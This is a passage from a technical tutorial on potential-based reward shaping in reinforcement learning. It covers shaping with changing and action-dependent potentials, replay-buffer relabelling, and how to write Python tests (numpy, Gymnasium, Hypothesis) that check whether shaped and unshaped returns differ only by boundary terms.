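Value normalisation, as in Pop-Art, causes a similar mismatch. On the finishing path, the true values have a mean of 9.03 and a standard deviation of 0.78, while the values of the shaped task have a mean of 4.03 and a standard deviation of 1.67. An offset learner that normalises the full values therefore scales its errors differently from a shaped learner. Subtracting Φ(s) from each target before computing the statistics makes the two learners match again, and it also works for learners that compress their targets with a logarithm or similar function.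 Without this subtraction, the offset learner may still train well, but it no longer matches the shaped one exactly.

A learner without a value function has nothing to add the offset to. The simplest policy-gradient methods, for example, weight each action by the return that followed it. If an episode terminates, shaping lowers the return from each state s by Φ(s), so subtracting Φ(s) from the unshaped return gives the same update. Methods that score a policy only by its total return gain nothing from either approach if every episode starts in the same state, because shaping then lowers every score by the same amount, Φ(s_0).

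| Method | When to choose it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Shape the reward | The learner's code is hard to change, or several different learners must use the same task | Order of wrappers, matching γ, last potential, resets |
| Initialise the table | The learner keeps a separate value for every state and action, and Φ is fixed | Terminal entries are 0; the policy depends only on differences between Q-values |
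| Add a value offset | The learner uses a neural network and its code is open to change, especially if it clips or normalises rewards | Same fixed Φ in predictions and targets, processed units, no bound or normalisation on f + Φ if exact equality matters |

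## Potentials that change during training or depend on the action

So far, the potential has been a fixed function of the state. Two common kinds of guidance don't fit that form. A potential learned from experience changes during training, and advice such as "push the cart towards the side the pole leans to" depends on the action as well as the state. Researchers have extended shaping to both, but the code has to follow stricter rules, and one published method turned out to change the optimal policy.

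### Read each state's potential once

Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential may change at every step. Write Φ(s, t) for the potential of s at time t. As Bahrpeyma restates the result, the shaping term is then F = γΦ(s′, t+1) − Φ(s, t). Each intermediate potential appears both times as Φ(s_t, t), so the sum still telescopes:

```
Σ γ^t [ γΦ(s_{t+1}, t+1) − Φ(s_t, t) ]  =  γ^T Φ(s_T, T) − Φ(s_0, 0)
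```

Terminal states still need a potential of 0. In a task that never ends, the potentials must stay within fixed bounds at all times.

In code, this means computing a state's potential when the agent arrives, storing the number, and subtracting that same number when the agent leaves. The wrapper in the section on resets already does this on ordinary steps. Its `reset` method needs a change, however, because it recomputes the stored potentials of all copies of the simulator even when only some of them reset. For a copy in the middle of an episode, that is a second reading, which may differ from the first:

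```
new = np.array(self.potential(obs), dtype=float)
if mask is None:
    self.phi = new
else:
    self.phi[mask] = new[mask]          # leave the running copies alone
```

A tempting alternative is to compute both potentials from the current version of Φ at every step and then update Φ. This leaves a residue:

```
  Σ γ^t [ γΦ(s_{t+1}, t) − Φ(s_t, t) ]                t = 0 … T−1
= γ^T Φ(s_T, T−1) − Φ(s_0, 0)
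  + Σ γ^t [ Φ(s_t, t−1) − Φ(s_t, t) ]                 t = 1 … T−1
```

In the three-state task, updating Φ(s1) from 5 to 6 after the agent enters s1 but before it leaves produces the −0.9 error calculated in the first section.

This fault penalises the agent for visiting states whose potential is rising and rewards it for visiting those whose potential is falling. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays where the potential rises by only 0.01 per step loses 0.99 in total return. If the potential measures novelty and falls with each visit, the fault acts as an extra exploration bonus, which could be mistaken for a benefit of the shaping.

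### Old values and new potentials

Even when the shaping terms telescope correctly, a learner that stores value estimates can rank actions wrongly. At time t, shaping lowers the value of every action in s by Φ(s, t), but the learner may have last updated two of those actions at different times. Suppose that at s2, without shaping, finishing is worth 10 and returning is worth 7.29. If the learner last updated finishing when Φ(s2) was 8 and returning when it was 5, its stored values are 2 and 2.29, so it prefers to return. The error disappears once the learner updates both actions under the same potential.

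Bahrpeyma stresses that Devlin and Kudenko's theorem concerns the optimal policies of the shaped task and doesn't describe learning over a finite time. If Φ changes on a schedule set in advance, adding the time to the state is enough to define the shaped task. If Φ depends on the learner's parameters, the shaped task's state must include those parameters to be well defined, and Bahrpeyma warns against claiming invariance for the original task on that basis.

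### Replay buffers

A replay buffer prolongs the problem of old potentials because the learner keeps reusing transitions from many stages of training. For example, the buffer might store a move from s1 to s2 when their potentials are 5 and 8, and the learner might draw that move again when they are 6 and 9.

| What the code does | Shaping term | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
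| Keeps the stored term | 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2 | Telescoping along the original episode | A batch mixes several potentials |
| Recomputes both potentials | 0.9 × 9 − 6 = 2.1 | The fixed-potential guarantee within the batch | The reward the agent originally received |
| Recomputes only Φ(s′) | 0.9 × 9 − 5 = 3.1 | Nothing | Telescoping |

For a learner that bootstraps after one step, recomputing both potentials from one snapshot per batch is usually better than storing the shaping terms. The learner never sees the original episode in order, so telescoping along it helps little. With stored terms, the wrong comparison at s2 can persist as long as both transitions stay in the buffer.

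Wiewiora's theorem on initial values shows that, for a tabular learner, a new snapshot of the potential has the same effect as adding Φ_new(s) − Φ_old(s) to every Q-value of an unshaped learner at that moment. The greedy action doesn't change immediately, but later updates start from the new values. The learner can still reach the optimal policy if the changes in the potential die out and it keeps trying all actions, but its Q-values won't settle if the potential keeps changing.

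Recomputing the shaping reward requires the buffer to store the processed base reward and the inputs to Φ for both states. A learner that sums rewards over several steps before bootstrapping should use either one snapshot of Φ for the whole sum or the original arrival and departure potentials for every step.

Bahrpeyma suggests changing the potential only at set intervals and emptying or reweighting the replay buffer each time. The target network should refresh on the same schedule. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study comparing these options. PPO and other on-policy methods have no old transitions to relabel, but their critics' targets still shift when the potential changes.

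### The learner's own value estimate as the potential

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use Φ(s) = η max Q(s, a), where Q is the learner's current estimate and η sets the strength of the shaping. The designer doesn't have to invent a potential, only choose η. In DQN, the change is small:

```
with torch.no_grad():
    v      = net(obs).max(dim=1).values
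    v_next = net(next_obs).max(dim=1).values
    shaping = eta * (gamma * (1 - ends) * v_next - v)
    target  = base + shaping \
              + gamma * (1 - ends) * target_net(next_obs).max(dim=1).values
```

The factor `1 - ends` sets the last potential to 0 exactly when the learner doesn't bootstrap. Both potentials come from the current network at the moment of the update, so this is the one-snapshot method. The current network performed far better than the slower-changing target network, which Adamczyk and colleagues had expected to give a more stable potential. Because the shaping happens inside the learner, the usual Atari reward clipping comes before it, which is the correct order.

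They prove convergence for a table when every update replaces the whole estimate with its target and η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). In this range each update brings any two tables closer together, so the estimates approach a single limit. If V0 and Q0 are the optimal values of the unshaped task, the limits are:

```
V = V0 / (1 + η)        Φ = η V0 / (1 + η)        Q(s,a) = Q0(s,a) − η V0(s) / (1 + η)
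```

The theorem as printed gives V0/(1 + η) for the potential, but its proof gives the value above. The shift in Q depends only on the state, so the optimal policy is unchanged. With η = 1, the potentials in the three-state task would settle at 4.05, 4.5 and 5. At s2, finishing would have a Q-value of 5 and returning would have 2.29, so the gap would be the usual 2.71.

However, the proof covers positive η only up to about 0.053 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.005 at γ = 0.99. For larger η, the limits above still solve the equations, but the proof does not guarantee that the learner reaches them.

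On 40 Atari games, Adamczyk and colleagues tried η from 0.5 to 10 with γ = 0.99, so even the smallest value was about 100 times the proven limit. The best value overall was about 2. The median score across games, on a scale where 100% is human performance, rose from 45% to 60%. Performance improved by more than 10% in 21 games and fell in 6. These counts are biased in favour of shaping, because for each game they chose the best of six settings using the same five runs that they compared with the baseline. Negative η performed worse in all their neural-network tests, although the proof covers values down to −1.

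The potential's effect is also hard to separate from that of the learning rate. For a learner that estimates only state values, the shaped error is:

```
r + γηV(s′) − ηV(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)  =  (1 + η) [ r/(1 + η) + γV(s′) − V(s) ]
```

This is the error of an unshaped learner with the reward divided by 1 + η and the learning rate multiplied by 1 + η. It may explain why large η works in practice, since DQN moves only a small step towards each target. In Q-learning, the gap between the best action and the others also keeps its full size while the state values shrink. A fair baseline would be an unshaped learner with its learning rate and reward scale tuned over a similar range.

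### Potentials from a vision-language model

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* learns the potential from a vision-language model's preferences. The model compares pairs of images from training and picks the one closer to a goal described in words. A smaller network r(s) learns to reproduce these preferences, and the potential of a non-terminal state is 0.9 times the sigmoid of r(s). Since this potential stays between 0 and 0.9 and the goal reward is 1, the shaped reward for reaching the goal stays positive.

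After each round of new labels, the method retrains r and recomputes the shaping rewards in the replay buffer. The paper bases its claim of invariance on Devlin and Kudenko's result. Bahrpeyma objects that the description leaves unclear whether both potentials are recomputed or only one. If only one is, the shaping rewards no longer telescope. Recomputing both gives a series of tasks with fixed potentials, so invariance holds for each snapshot, but this isn't the process that Devlin and Kudenko's theorem covers.

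Anyone implementing the method should refresh both, and will have to store more than the published pseudocode does. The pseudocode's replay buffer contains the shaped reward but not the base reward, and the images are in a separate collection. The test episodes end only at a time limit, so whether the last potential should be 0 depends on whether the learner bootstraps at that limit.

In an unusually harsh test on a door-opening task, an artificial labeller replaced the vision-language model and gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Even when every label was wrong, the agents learned to optimise the real reward, though they tended to start more slowly than unshaped agents. Adding the learned preference score directly to the reward, without the potential form, led to worse policies on several other tasks. These results support the method in practice, but they can't guarantee the same outcome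 for every potential the network might learn.

### Why an action's potential has to be added back

If the potential depends on the action, the shaping term becomes F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. The shaped Q-value is then Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a). Because Φ(s, a) can differ between actions, subtracting it can change which action has the highest Q-value.

Suppose a designer wants to encourage finishing at s2 and gives finishing a potential of 8 and returning a potential of 2. The shaped values are 10 − 8 = 2 for finishing and 7.29 − 2 = 5.29 for returning, so a greedy agent returns instead. The agent has to choose the action with the largest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a), which restores the original values of 10 and 7.29.

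The value offset leaves the optimal policy unchanged if the program uses f(s, a) + Φ(s, a) both to choose actions and to compute targets. If Φ is fixed and the values are stored in a table, this is the same as initializing the table to Φ(s, a). Unlike a state potential, an action potential must stay in the program after training, because choosing actions by f alone may give a different policy.

### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

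Designers often find it easier to reward good actions than to construct a potential. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed learning the potential from such rewards. Call the advice reward R†(s, a). Their program trains a second table Φ(s, a) on the reward −R† while the main learner trains on the task, and uses successive versions of the table as a changing potential. Once Φ has converged, it satisfies:

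```
Φ(s,a) = −R†(s,a) + γ E[ Φ(s′,a′) ]      so      E[ γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) ] = R†(s,a)
```

The average shaping term thus equals the reward the designer asked for. Harutyunyan and colleagues also claimed that the shaped and unshaped Q-values differ only by the initial potential Φ_0(s, a). If Φ_0 is 0 everywhere, the agent could then act greedily on its shaped Q-values without adding the potential back.

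Behboudian and colleagues found the flaw in using the initial potential Φ_0 as the correction. The shaping terms from time t onwards sum to −Φ_t(s, a), where Φ_t is the potential at time t, so Φ_0 is the right correction only for the first action of the first episode. Starting the potential at 0 therefore doesn't remove the bias later.

The two claims also conflict. If the shaping term averages R† and the agent acts greedily on the result, the agent is optimising the base reward plus R†, and an arbitrary R† can change the best policy. For example, the bonus of 3 points for each step up made circling optimal in the three-state task. For an agent that circles, the second table converges to 0 for finishing at s2 and about −18.9 for returning. Subtracting these from the base values of 10 and 0 gives 10 and 18.9, so the agent keeps circling. Adding the current Φ back gives 10 and 0, so the agent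 finishes.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested their method only with helpful advice, on a grid and a pole-balancing task, where it sped up learning. Behboudian and colleagues tested it on a two-by-two grid with advice that rewarded moving away from the goal. Harutyunyan's method didn't converge to the optimal policy there, even with more exploration. Adding back the current Φ fixed this, but with helpful advice the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent without shaping.

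They attribute the slowdown to the changing potential. Positive advice keeps pushing Φ further below 0. If the learner updated an action worth 0 when its potential was −1, it stored 0 − (−1) = 1. Adding back a later potential of −3 gives −2, so the advised action looks worse than it is. If the potential depended only on the state, actions updated at the same time would share this error and their ranking would not change, but here the error can differ for each action.

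### Advice that fades out

Behboudian and colleagues' own remedy, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward unchanged. The main table Q learns from the base reward alone, and the advice affects only the choice of action:

```
choose the action with the largest   Q(s,a) − ξ Φ(s,a)
after each episode:                  ξ = max(0, ξ − 1/C)        # ξ starts at 1
```

The minus sign is there because Φ learns from the negated advice. The optimal policy stays the same if ξ reaches exactly 0 with enough training left for the learner to converge without advice. The published rule subtracts 1/C until ξ equals 0, but rounding error can make ξ miss 0. With C = 5, subtracting 0.2 from 1 five times in ordinary floating-point arithmetic leaves about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the next value is about −0.2 and ξ keeps falling. The `max` prevents this by keeping ξ from going below 0.

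With helpful advice, PIES learned faster than the unshaped agent, and it still found the optimal policy when the advice was harmful. But in the small grid, the best C was 50 for helpful advice and 5 for harmful advice, so choosing C well requires some idea of how good the advice is.

### Paying the bonus back

Exploration bonuses usually depend on the agent's training history, so they don't fit a simple Φ(s). Potential-based intrinsic motivation lets the agent collect such a bonus F_t at every step and takes the total back at the end of the episode. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, restate the method. For an episode with steps 0 to N − 1, the last step should receive the following in place of its own bonus:

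```
F′_{N−1} = − Σ γ^{i−(N−1)} F_i           i = 0 … N−2
```

With bonuses of 3 for the two steps up in the three-state task, the amount subtracted on finishing is 3/0.81 + 3/0.9, or about 7.04. Discounted to the start of the episode, this is 5.7, which equals the discounted sum of the bonuses. The formula in Forbes and colleagues' summary has i − N in the exponent, which makes the subtraction too large by a factor of 1/γ. Their more general formula, generalised reward matching, agrees with the version above.

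The optimal policy is guaranteed to stay unchanged only if episodes end, the code subtracts every bonus exactly once, adjusted for discounting, and no bonus depends on later actions. In long episodes, subtracting early bonuses at the end can require very large amounts. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first of 1,000 steps requires subtracting about 23,000 on the last. Generalised reward matching can instead subtract each bonus after D steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. With D = 10, the subtraction for a bonus of 1 is only about 1.11.

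### Correcting only the harmful part of a bonus

Forbes and colleagues' own method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), lets the agent keep some of the bonus. It uses separate estimates of the value from the task, V_E and Q_E, and the value from bonuses, V_I. For an action that is worse than the best one in the real task, it limits the bonus F to:

```
V_E(s) − Q_E(s,a) + V_I(s) − γ V_I(s′) − ε
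```

The small constant ε keeps the action strictly worse after shaping. For the best actions, the same expression without ε is a minimum instead of a maximum, so they all stay equally good.

With the bonus of 3 for each step up, an agent that finishes has V_I(s0) = 5.7 and V_I(s2) = 0. The limit for returning from s2 is 10 − 7.29 + 0 − 0.9 × 5.7 = −2.42, less ε. The method replaces the bonus of 0 for returning with a penalty of just over 2.42 and leaves the other bonuses alone. Finishing from s0 now gives a return of 8.1 + 5.7 = 13.8, and circling forever gives slightly less, so the optimal policy is unchanged even though the bonuses don't cancel.

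This calculation uses exact values, which a program doesn't have during training. The practical version uses the learner's estimates instead, and Bahrpeyma notes that its guarantee assumes training settles only on stable policies. Early in training, a wrong estimate can take the bonus away from a good action. Forbes and colleagues tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, and report that it outperformed the plain exploration bonus, whereas PIES, potential-based intrinsic motivation and generalised reward matching did not.

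## Testing that shaped and unshaped returns differ only at the boundaries

You can catch most faults in shaping code by computing an episode's return with and without shaping and checking that the two differ only by the boundary terms. Grześ notes that this holds with or without discounting, so the same test covers both cases.

The test needs four records from one episode: the states s_0 to s_T, the processed base rewards, the rewards the learner received, and how the episode ended. It discounts both lists of rewards with the learner's γ and subtracts the unshaped return from the shaped one. The difference must be −Φ(s_0) if the episode terminated, or if a time limit truncated it and the learner doesn't bootstrap from s_T. If the episode was truncated and the learner does bootstrap from s_T, the difference must be γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

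On the finishing path of the three-state task, the shaped return minus the base return is 6.1 − 8.1 = −2. If a time limit stops the agent at s2 after two steps, the shaped return is 2.5 + 0.9 × 2.2 = 4.48 and the base return is 0. The expected difference is also 0.81 × 8 − 2 = 4.48.

### The code

```python
import numpy as np

def returns(rewards, gamma):
    """The return from each step to the end of the record."""
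    out, total = np.zeros(len(rewards)), 0.0
    for t in reversed(range(len(rewards))):
        total = rewards[t] + gamma * total
        out[t] = total
    return out

def return_test(phi, base, received, gamma, keep_last, dtype=np.float32):
    phi, base, received = (np.asarray(x, dtype=np.float64)
                           for x in (phi, base, received))
    T = len(received)
    assert T > 0 and len(base) == T and len(phi) == T + 1

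    end = phi[-1] if keep_last else 0.0
    steps_left = np.arange(T, 0, -1)
    expected = gamma ** steps_left * end - phi[:-1]
    error = returns(received, gamma) - returns(base, gamma) - expected

    size = np.abs(base).max() + 2 * np.abs(phi).max()
    tolerance = 4 * np.finfo(dtype).eps * size * returns(np.ones(T), gamma)
    wrong = np.flatnonzero(~(np.abs(error) <= tolerance))
    assert wrong.size == 0, f"last wrong return: step {wrong[-1]}, errors {error}"

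return_test(phi=[2, 5, 8, 8], base=[0, 0, 10], received=[2.5, 2.2, 2.0],
            gamma=0.9, keep_last=False)                    # passes
```

`phi` holds the potentials of all T + 1 states. The last entry is the raw value of the potential function, which is 8 for the finished state here. The test replaces it with 0 unless `keep_last` is true. If the test took the terminal potential from the shaping code instead, a wrapper that left it at 8 would pass.

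`keep_last` should be true only for a truncation where the learner bootstraps. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* mention that on-policy programs often skip the extra value estimate for an episode's last observation, on the assumption that environments only terminate. It is therefore worth checking whether the learner bootstraps, for example by making its value function return 1,000 for every state and seeing whether the target at a time limit contains γ × 1,000.

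The line that defines `wrong` is written so that the test fails if any number is NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation). The simpler `np.abs(error) > tolerance` is false for NaN, so a broken reward would pass the test.

### Where the numbers should come from

The test should read the received rewards from the learner's own storage, after every wrapper and any processing inside the learner. In an example in the source of Gymnasium's NormalizeReward, the wrapper changes the mean reward from about −0.034 to −0.160 and the standard deviation from 0.029 to 0.278, with the same seeds. A fixed divisor would scale both by the same factor, but these factors are about 4.8 and 9.6 because the divisor changes during the run. A test that reads the rewards before this wrapper would pass regardless of what the wrapper does to the shaping terms.

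The test should also take the discount factor γ from the learner. If it reads γ from the shaping wrapper, it can't detect when the wrapper's γ differs from the learner's.

The states and base rewards should come from a separate record, made before the shaping code runs. A small wrapper around each simulator can keep one:

```python
class Tap(gym.Wrapper):
    """Goes outside clipping, scaling and frame skipping, inside shaping."""
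    def __init__(self, env):
        super().__init__(env)
        self.episodes = []

    def reset(self, **kwargs):
        obs, info = self.env.reset(**kwargs)
        self.episodes.append({"states": [np.copy(obs)], "base": []})
        return obs, info

    def step(self, action):
        obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = self.env.step(action)
        episode = self.episodes[-1]
        episode["states"].append(np.copy(obs))
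        episode["base"].append(reward)
        episode["terminated"] = terminated
        return obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info
```

If the program runs several simulators in parallel, each one gets its own `Tap` before the program combines them. The last step of each episode then returns the true last observation to the `Tap`, whichever reset mode the combined environment uses, so the record doesn't depend on `final_obs`. This works with SyncVectorEnv, which runs all simulators in one process, but AsyncVectorEnv runs them in separate processes, where the test cannot easily reach the records.

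The test then applies its own copy of the potential function to the recorded states. If it instead read the wrapper's stored potentials, which would be easier, a wrapper that used the wrong observation would supply the same wrong potential to the test.

Some projects divide all shaped rewards by a fixed constant, which is harmless but makes the test fail. Multiplying the received rewards by that constant before the comparison fixes the test. No single constant can correct for a divisor that changes during training, so the test will still detect that fault.

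### Random actions and large random potentials

Since the identity holds for every sequence of states, random actions are good enough to test it. They also lead to states that a trained agent avoids, such as crashes. But they may never reach the goal, so a test on a real simulator should count terminations and truncations and fail if either count is zero. A short scripted sequence of actions can produce an ending that random actions don't reach.

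Random potentials between −1,000 and 1,000 are better for the test than the designer's own potential, which can hide a fault if it is 0 at the start or goal, or nearly the same in neighbouring states. Random potentials make almost every mix-up between two states visible. They also push shaped rewards past any clipping limit, whereas the designer's potential might do so only on a rare map. For a task with numbered states, a table of random numbers is enough. For continuous observations, 1,000 × sin(w·s + b) with fixed random w and b gives every state its own repeatable value.

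The potentials shouldn't be much larger than that. Near 100 million, neighbouring float32 numbers are 8 apart, so a base reward of 1 would be lost to rounding when the code added it to the shaping term. The designer's potential needs a separate check, because testing with a random table can't show that the real function depends on running normalisation or returns NaN in some states.

### Repeating the test from every step

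The listing compares shaped and unshaped returns from every step of the episode. From step t, the shaped return minus the unshaped return should be −Φ(s_t), plus the discounted potential of the last state if `keep_last` is true. An error e in the reward at step j changes the return from each step t ≤ j by γ^(j−t) e and does not affect returns from later steps. The last wrong return therefore starts at the last faulty step. Subtracting γ times the next return's error from each return's error gives the error in that step's reward, which identifies every faulty step.

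This is how common faults affect the finishing path:

| Fault | Difference from step 0 | From step 1 | From step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −5 | −8 |
| Clipping to ±1 after shaping | 1.90 | 1 | 0 |
| γ = 1 in the shaping term | −0.78 | −4.2 | −8 |
| Terminal potential left at 8 | 3.83 | 1.48 | −0.8 |
| Last shaping term missing | 4.48 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Φ(s1) is 5 on arrival, 6 on departure | −2.9 | −6 | −8 |
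| Potential of 8 kept from the previous episode | −8 | −5 | −8 |
| Potential of 0 kept from the previous episode | 0 | −5 | −8 |
| Shaping wrapper applied twice | −4 | −10 | −16 |
| Running divisor of 1, 2, 4 after shaping | 1.87 | −0.7 | −2 |

The clipping row compares the clipped shaped rewards with a base reward that is also clipped, to 1. If the record contains the unclipped base reward of 10, the first reading is −5.39 instead of 1.90. The test fails either way, but only 1.90 isolates the effect of clipping on the shaping terms. The running-divisor row likewise uses base rewards divided by the same 1, 2 and 4 as the shaped rewards.

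The other two columns show that the program applies shaping, although a reading of 0 from the start would, on its own, suggest that it doesn't. They also show that only the first step is wrong, because the wrapper kept a potential from the previous episode.

In long episodes, checking only the return from the start can miss a fault. Suppose a terminated episode has 1,000 steps, γ is 0.99, and the code leaves the terminal potential at 500. The return from the start is wrong by 500 × 0.99^1000, or about 0.02, which is less than the worst-case float32 rounding error, but the return from the last step is wrong by 495.

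A test can easily miss the fault described in the table of truncation cases in the section on time limits. If the learner bootstraps but the code sets the potential to zero at the time limit, the shaped return minus the unshaped return for an episode that stops at s2 is 2.5 − 4.5 = −2. The correct difference is 4.48, but a test that checks for −Φ(s_0) in every episode will still pass. With same-step resets, using the next episode's first observation in place of s2 gives −0.38.

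If the potential changes during training, the test has to use each state's potential at the time the agent arrived there. If the episode terminates, testing the return from the start requires only the initial state's potential when the episode began, so the test can check that the shaping terms telescope without a full record of how the potential changed.

### How large the tolerance should be

Computers round the result of almost every calculation. The relative spacing of floating-point numbers, `eps` in the listing, is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ for float32 and 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for float64, and one rounding changes a result by at most half that fraction of its size. Shaping one reward involves several roundings of numbers that can be about as large as the largest base reward plus twice the largest potential. The factor of 4 allows for eight roundings of that size per step, somewhat more than a typical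 wrapper performs.

These errors add up over the episode, discounted in the same way as the rewards. `returns(np.ones(T), gamma)` gives the sum of the discount weights, which is T without discounting and at most 1/(1 − γ) with it. With potentials up to 1,000, base rewards up to 1, γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the tolerance at the start is about 0.095 in float32 and 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ in float64. At the last step, the float32 tolerance is about 0.001.

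`dtype` should be the least precise format the rewards pass through. For example, if a wrapper computes rewards in float64 and the learner stores them in float32, `dtype` should be float32. The test converts everything to float64 first, so its own arithmetic adds almost no error.

A tolerance relative to the expected difference can make correct code fail the test. `pytest.approx`, a common tool for comparing decimal numbers in Python tests, allows an error of one millionth of the expected value by default. If Φ(s_0) is 2 and other potentials are near 1,000, the allowed error is 0.000002, but rounding a single reward of 1,500 to float32 can change it by 0.00006.

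### Why logged episode totals fail the test

Training programs usually log an episode's total reward without discounting. The shaping terms don't cancel in that total when γ is below 1. Khabibullaev and Dandekar work out what remains:

```
  Σ [ γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) ]                                  t = 0 … T−1
= Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)  −  (1 − γ) [ Φ(s_1) + … + Φ(s_T) ]
```

On the finishing path, the undiscounted sum of the shaping rewards is 2.5 + 2.2 − 8 = −3.3. Each extra lap through the three states lowers this sum by 1.5, so it is −18.3 for an agent that finishes after ten extra laps. The discounted sum is −2 in every case.

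Faulty code with γ = 1 in the shaping term gives 3 + 3 − 8 = −2, and extra laps add nothing. A test that checks whether logged totals differ by −Φ(s_0) would therefore fail the correct code and pass the faulty code.

In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's navigation tasks, the potential is −1 at the start and 0 at the goal, so the leftover part is positive. It adds up to 3.24 over a 324-step episode in which the agent stays as far from the goal as it started, and to about 0.1 over a successful 20-step episode. In three runs that never learned the task, episodes that timed out had total shaped rewards of 2.51 to 2.77, while those that reached the goal had 2.11 to 2.14, so ranking episodes by this total would have put the failures first.

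Adding 1 to all non-terminal potentials changed the sign of the leftover from shaping. In the runs that learned, the logged contribution from shaping was now −0.61 to −0.85 for timeouts and −0.10 to −0.16 for successes. Both potentials leave the discounted comparison between policies almost unchanged, so neither ordering of timeouts and successes indicates a bug.

A logged total can still reveal a large fault if the potentials have known limits. In these tasks, the potential based on straight-line distance stays between −1 and 0, so shaping can add at most 1 + 3.24 = 4.24 to the undiscounted total. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a bonus that rewarded progress but did not penalize retreat, and episodes that timed out had logged totals of 11.0 to 11.5, which no correctly shaped episode could reach. For routine monitoring, it is better to log the undiscounted base reward to judge performance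 and the discounted shaping sum to check the code.

### Cases to cover

Some faults appear only in particular kinds of episode, so one passing episode proves little:

| Case | How to set it up | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | End in several different terminal states with non-zero raw potentials | A terminal potential that is not 0 |
| Truncation | Set a very short time limit | A wrong last observation, or a mismatch with bootstrapping |
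| First step after a reset | Run at least one more episode after each kind of ending | A potential kept from the previous episode |
| Parallel environments | Give the copies different episode lengths | A reset in one copy that affects another |
| Frame skip | Let one decision last several frames, and end some episodes partway through a skip | Shaping on the wrong side of the frame skip |
| Multi-step returns | Read the summed rewards that the learner stores | A wrong power of γ |

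If the time-limit wrapper is outside the shaping wrapper, the shaping wrapper never receives the truncation flag, so it can't set the last potential to zero for a learner that doesn't bootstrap. The test should take the flag from the outermost wrapper.

For parallel environments, the test has to compare each environment's rewards with that environment's own record. In next-step mode, the comparison should leave out the call that only resets the simulator, and the test should check separately that the reward on that call is 0. Anyone who adapts the same-step sample code in the Farama Foundation's release notes should replace its `next_obs` key with `final_obs`.

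With a frame skip, the test compares states and rewards per decision, not per frame. If shaping is inside the frame skip, the `Tap` wrapper is too, and it records one reward per frame. The length check in `return_test` then fails before the program compares any returns.

A learner with multi-step returns adds up n discounted rewards before it bootstraps. The shaped sum from step t minus the unshaped sum should equal γ^n Φ(s_{t+n}) − Φ(s_t), or −Φ(s_t) if the episode terminates within the n steps. For two steps from s0 to s2, the difference is 0.81 × 8 − 2 = 4.48. If the code adds one shaping term to the finished sum and multiplies the last potential by γ instead of γ², the difference is 0.9 × 8 − 2 = 5.2. The same formula applies to a PPO batch that stops in the middle of an episode, so `return_test` can check it with `keep_last=True`.

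Programs that save and restore simulator states also need a test that saves a state, runs a few more steps, restores the saved state, and checks the return from there. Plangym, a library that gives planning programs access to simulators, stores the score of LunarLander's previous state in every snapshot, along with the positions of the bodies. Without that score, the first reward after restoring a snapshot would subtract the score of an unrelated state.

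### Generating the cases with Hypothesis

Property-based testing avoids the tedium of writing every combination by hand. The programmer describes the allowed inputs and a property that must always hold, and a library searches for inputs that break it. Hypothesis does this for Python and tries 100 random inputs per test by default. Its documentation includes a similar property, that a sequence of financial transactions must always balance.

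The test below generates whole episodes and plays them back through the vector shaping wrapper from the section on resets. `Script` is a fake simulator that ignores actions and returns rewards from a list. Each state has a unique number that indexes a table of random potentials.

```python
import gymnasium as gym
from gymnasium.vector import AutoresetMode, SyncVectorEnv
from hypothesis import example, given, settings, strategies as st

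class Script(gym.Env):
    action_space = gym.spaces.Discrete(1)
    observation_space = gym.spaces.Box(0, 2999, (1,), np.int64)

    def __init__(self, episodes, first):
        self.episodes, self.first, self.k = episodes, first, -1

    def observe(self):
        return np.array([self.first + 100 * self.k + self.t], dtype=np.int64)

    def reset(self, *, seed=None, options=None):
        self.k, self.t = (self.k + 1) % len(self.episodes), 0
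        return self.observe(), {}

    def step(self, action):
        rewards, terminates = self.episodes[self.k]
        reward = rewards[self.t]
        self.t += 1
        over = self.t == len(rewards)
        return (self.observe(), reward,
                over and terminates, over and not terminates, {})

episode = st.tuples(st.lists(st.floats(-10, 10), min_size=1, max_size=20),
                    st.booleans())                  # True: it terminates
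copies = st.lists(st.lists(episode, min_size=1, max_size=4),
                  min_size=1, max_size=3)

@settings(deadline=None)                            # no time limit per input
@given(copies=copies, seed=st.integers(0, 999), bootstraps=st.booleans(),
       gamma=st.sampled_from([0.5, 0.9, 0.99, 1.0]),
       mode=st.sampled_from([AutoresetMode.NEXT_STEP, AutoresetMode.SAME_STEP]))
@example(copies=[[([0.0, 0.0], False), ([0.0, 0.0, 10.0], True)]], seed=0,
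         bootstraps=True, gamma=0.9, mode=AutoresetMode.SAME_STEP)
def test_shaping(copies, seed, bootstraps, gamma, mode):
    n = len(copies)
    table = np.random.default_rng(seed).uniform(-1000, 1000, 3000)
    env = SyncVectorEnv([lambda c=c, i=i: Script(c, 1000 * i)
                         for i, c in enumerate(copies)], autoreset_mode=mode)
    env = PotentialShaping(env, lambda obs: table[obs[:, 0]], gamma, bootstraps)
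    env.reset()

    k, received = [0] * n, [[] for _ in range(n)]
    resetting = np.zeros(n, dtype=bool)
    for _ in range(100):
        _, reward, terminated, truncated, _ = env.step(np.zeros(n, dtype=np.int64))
        over = terminated | truncated
        for i in range(n):
            if resetting[i]:
                assert reward[i] == 0
                continue
            received[i].append(reward[i])
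            if over[i]:
                base, terminates = copies[i][k[i]]
                start = 1000 * i + 100 * k[i]
                return_test(table[start:start + len(base) + 1], base, received[i],
                            gamma, keep_last=bootstraps and not terminates,
                            dtype=np.float64)
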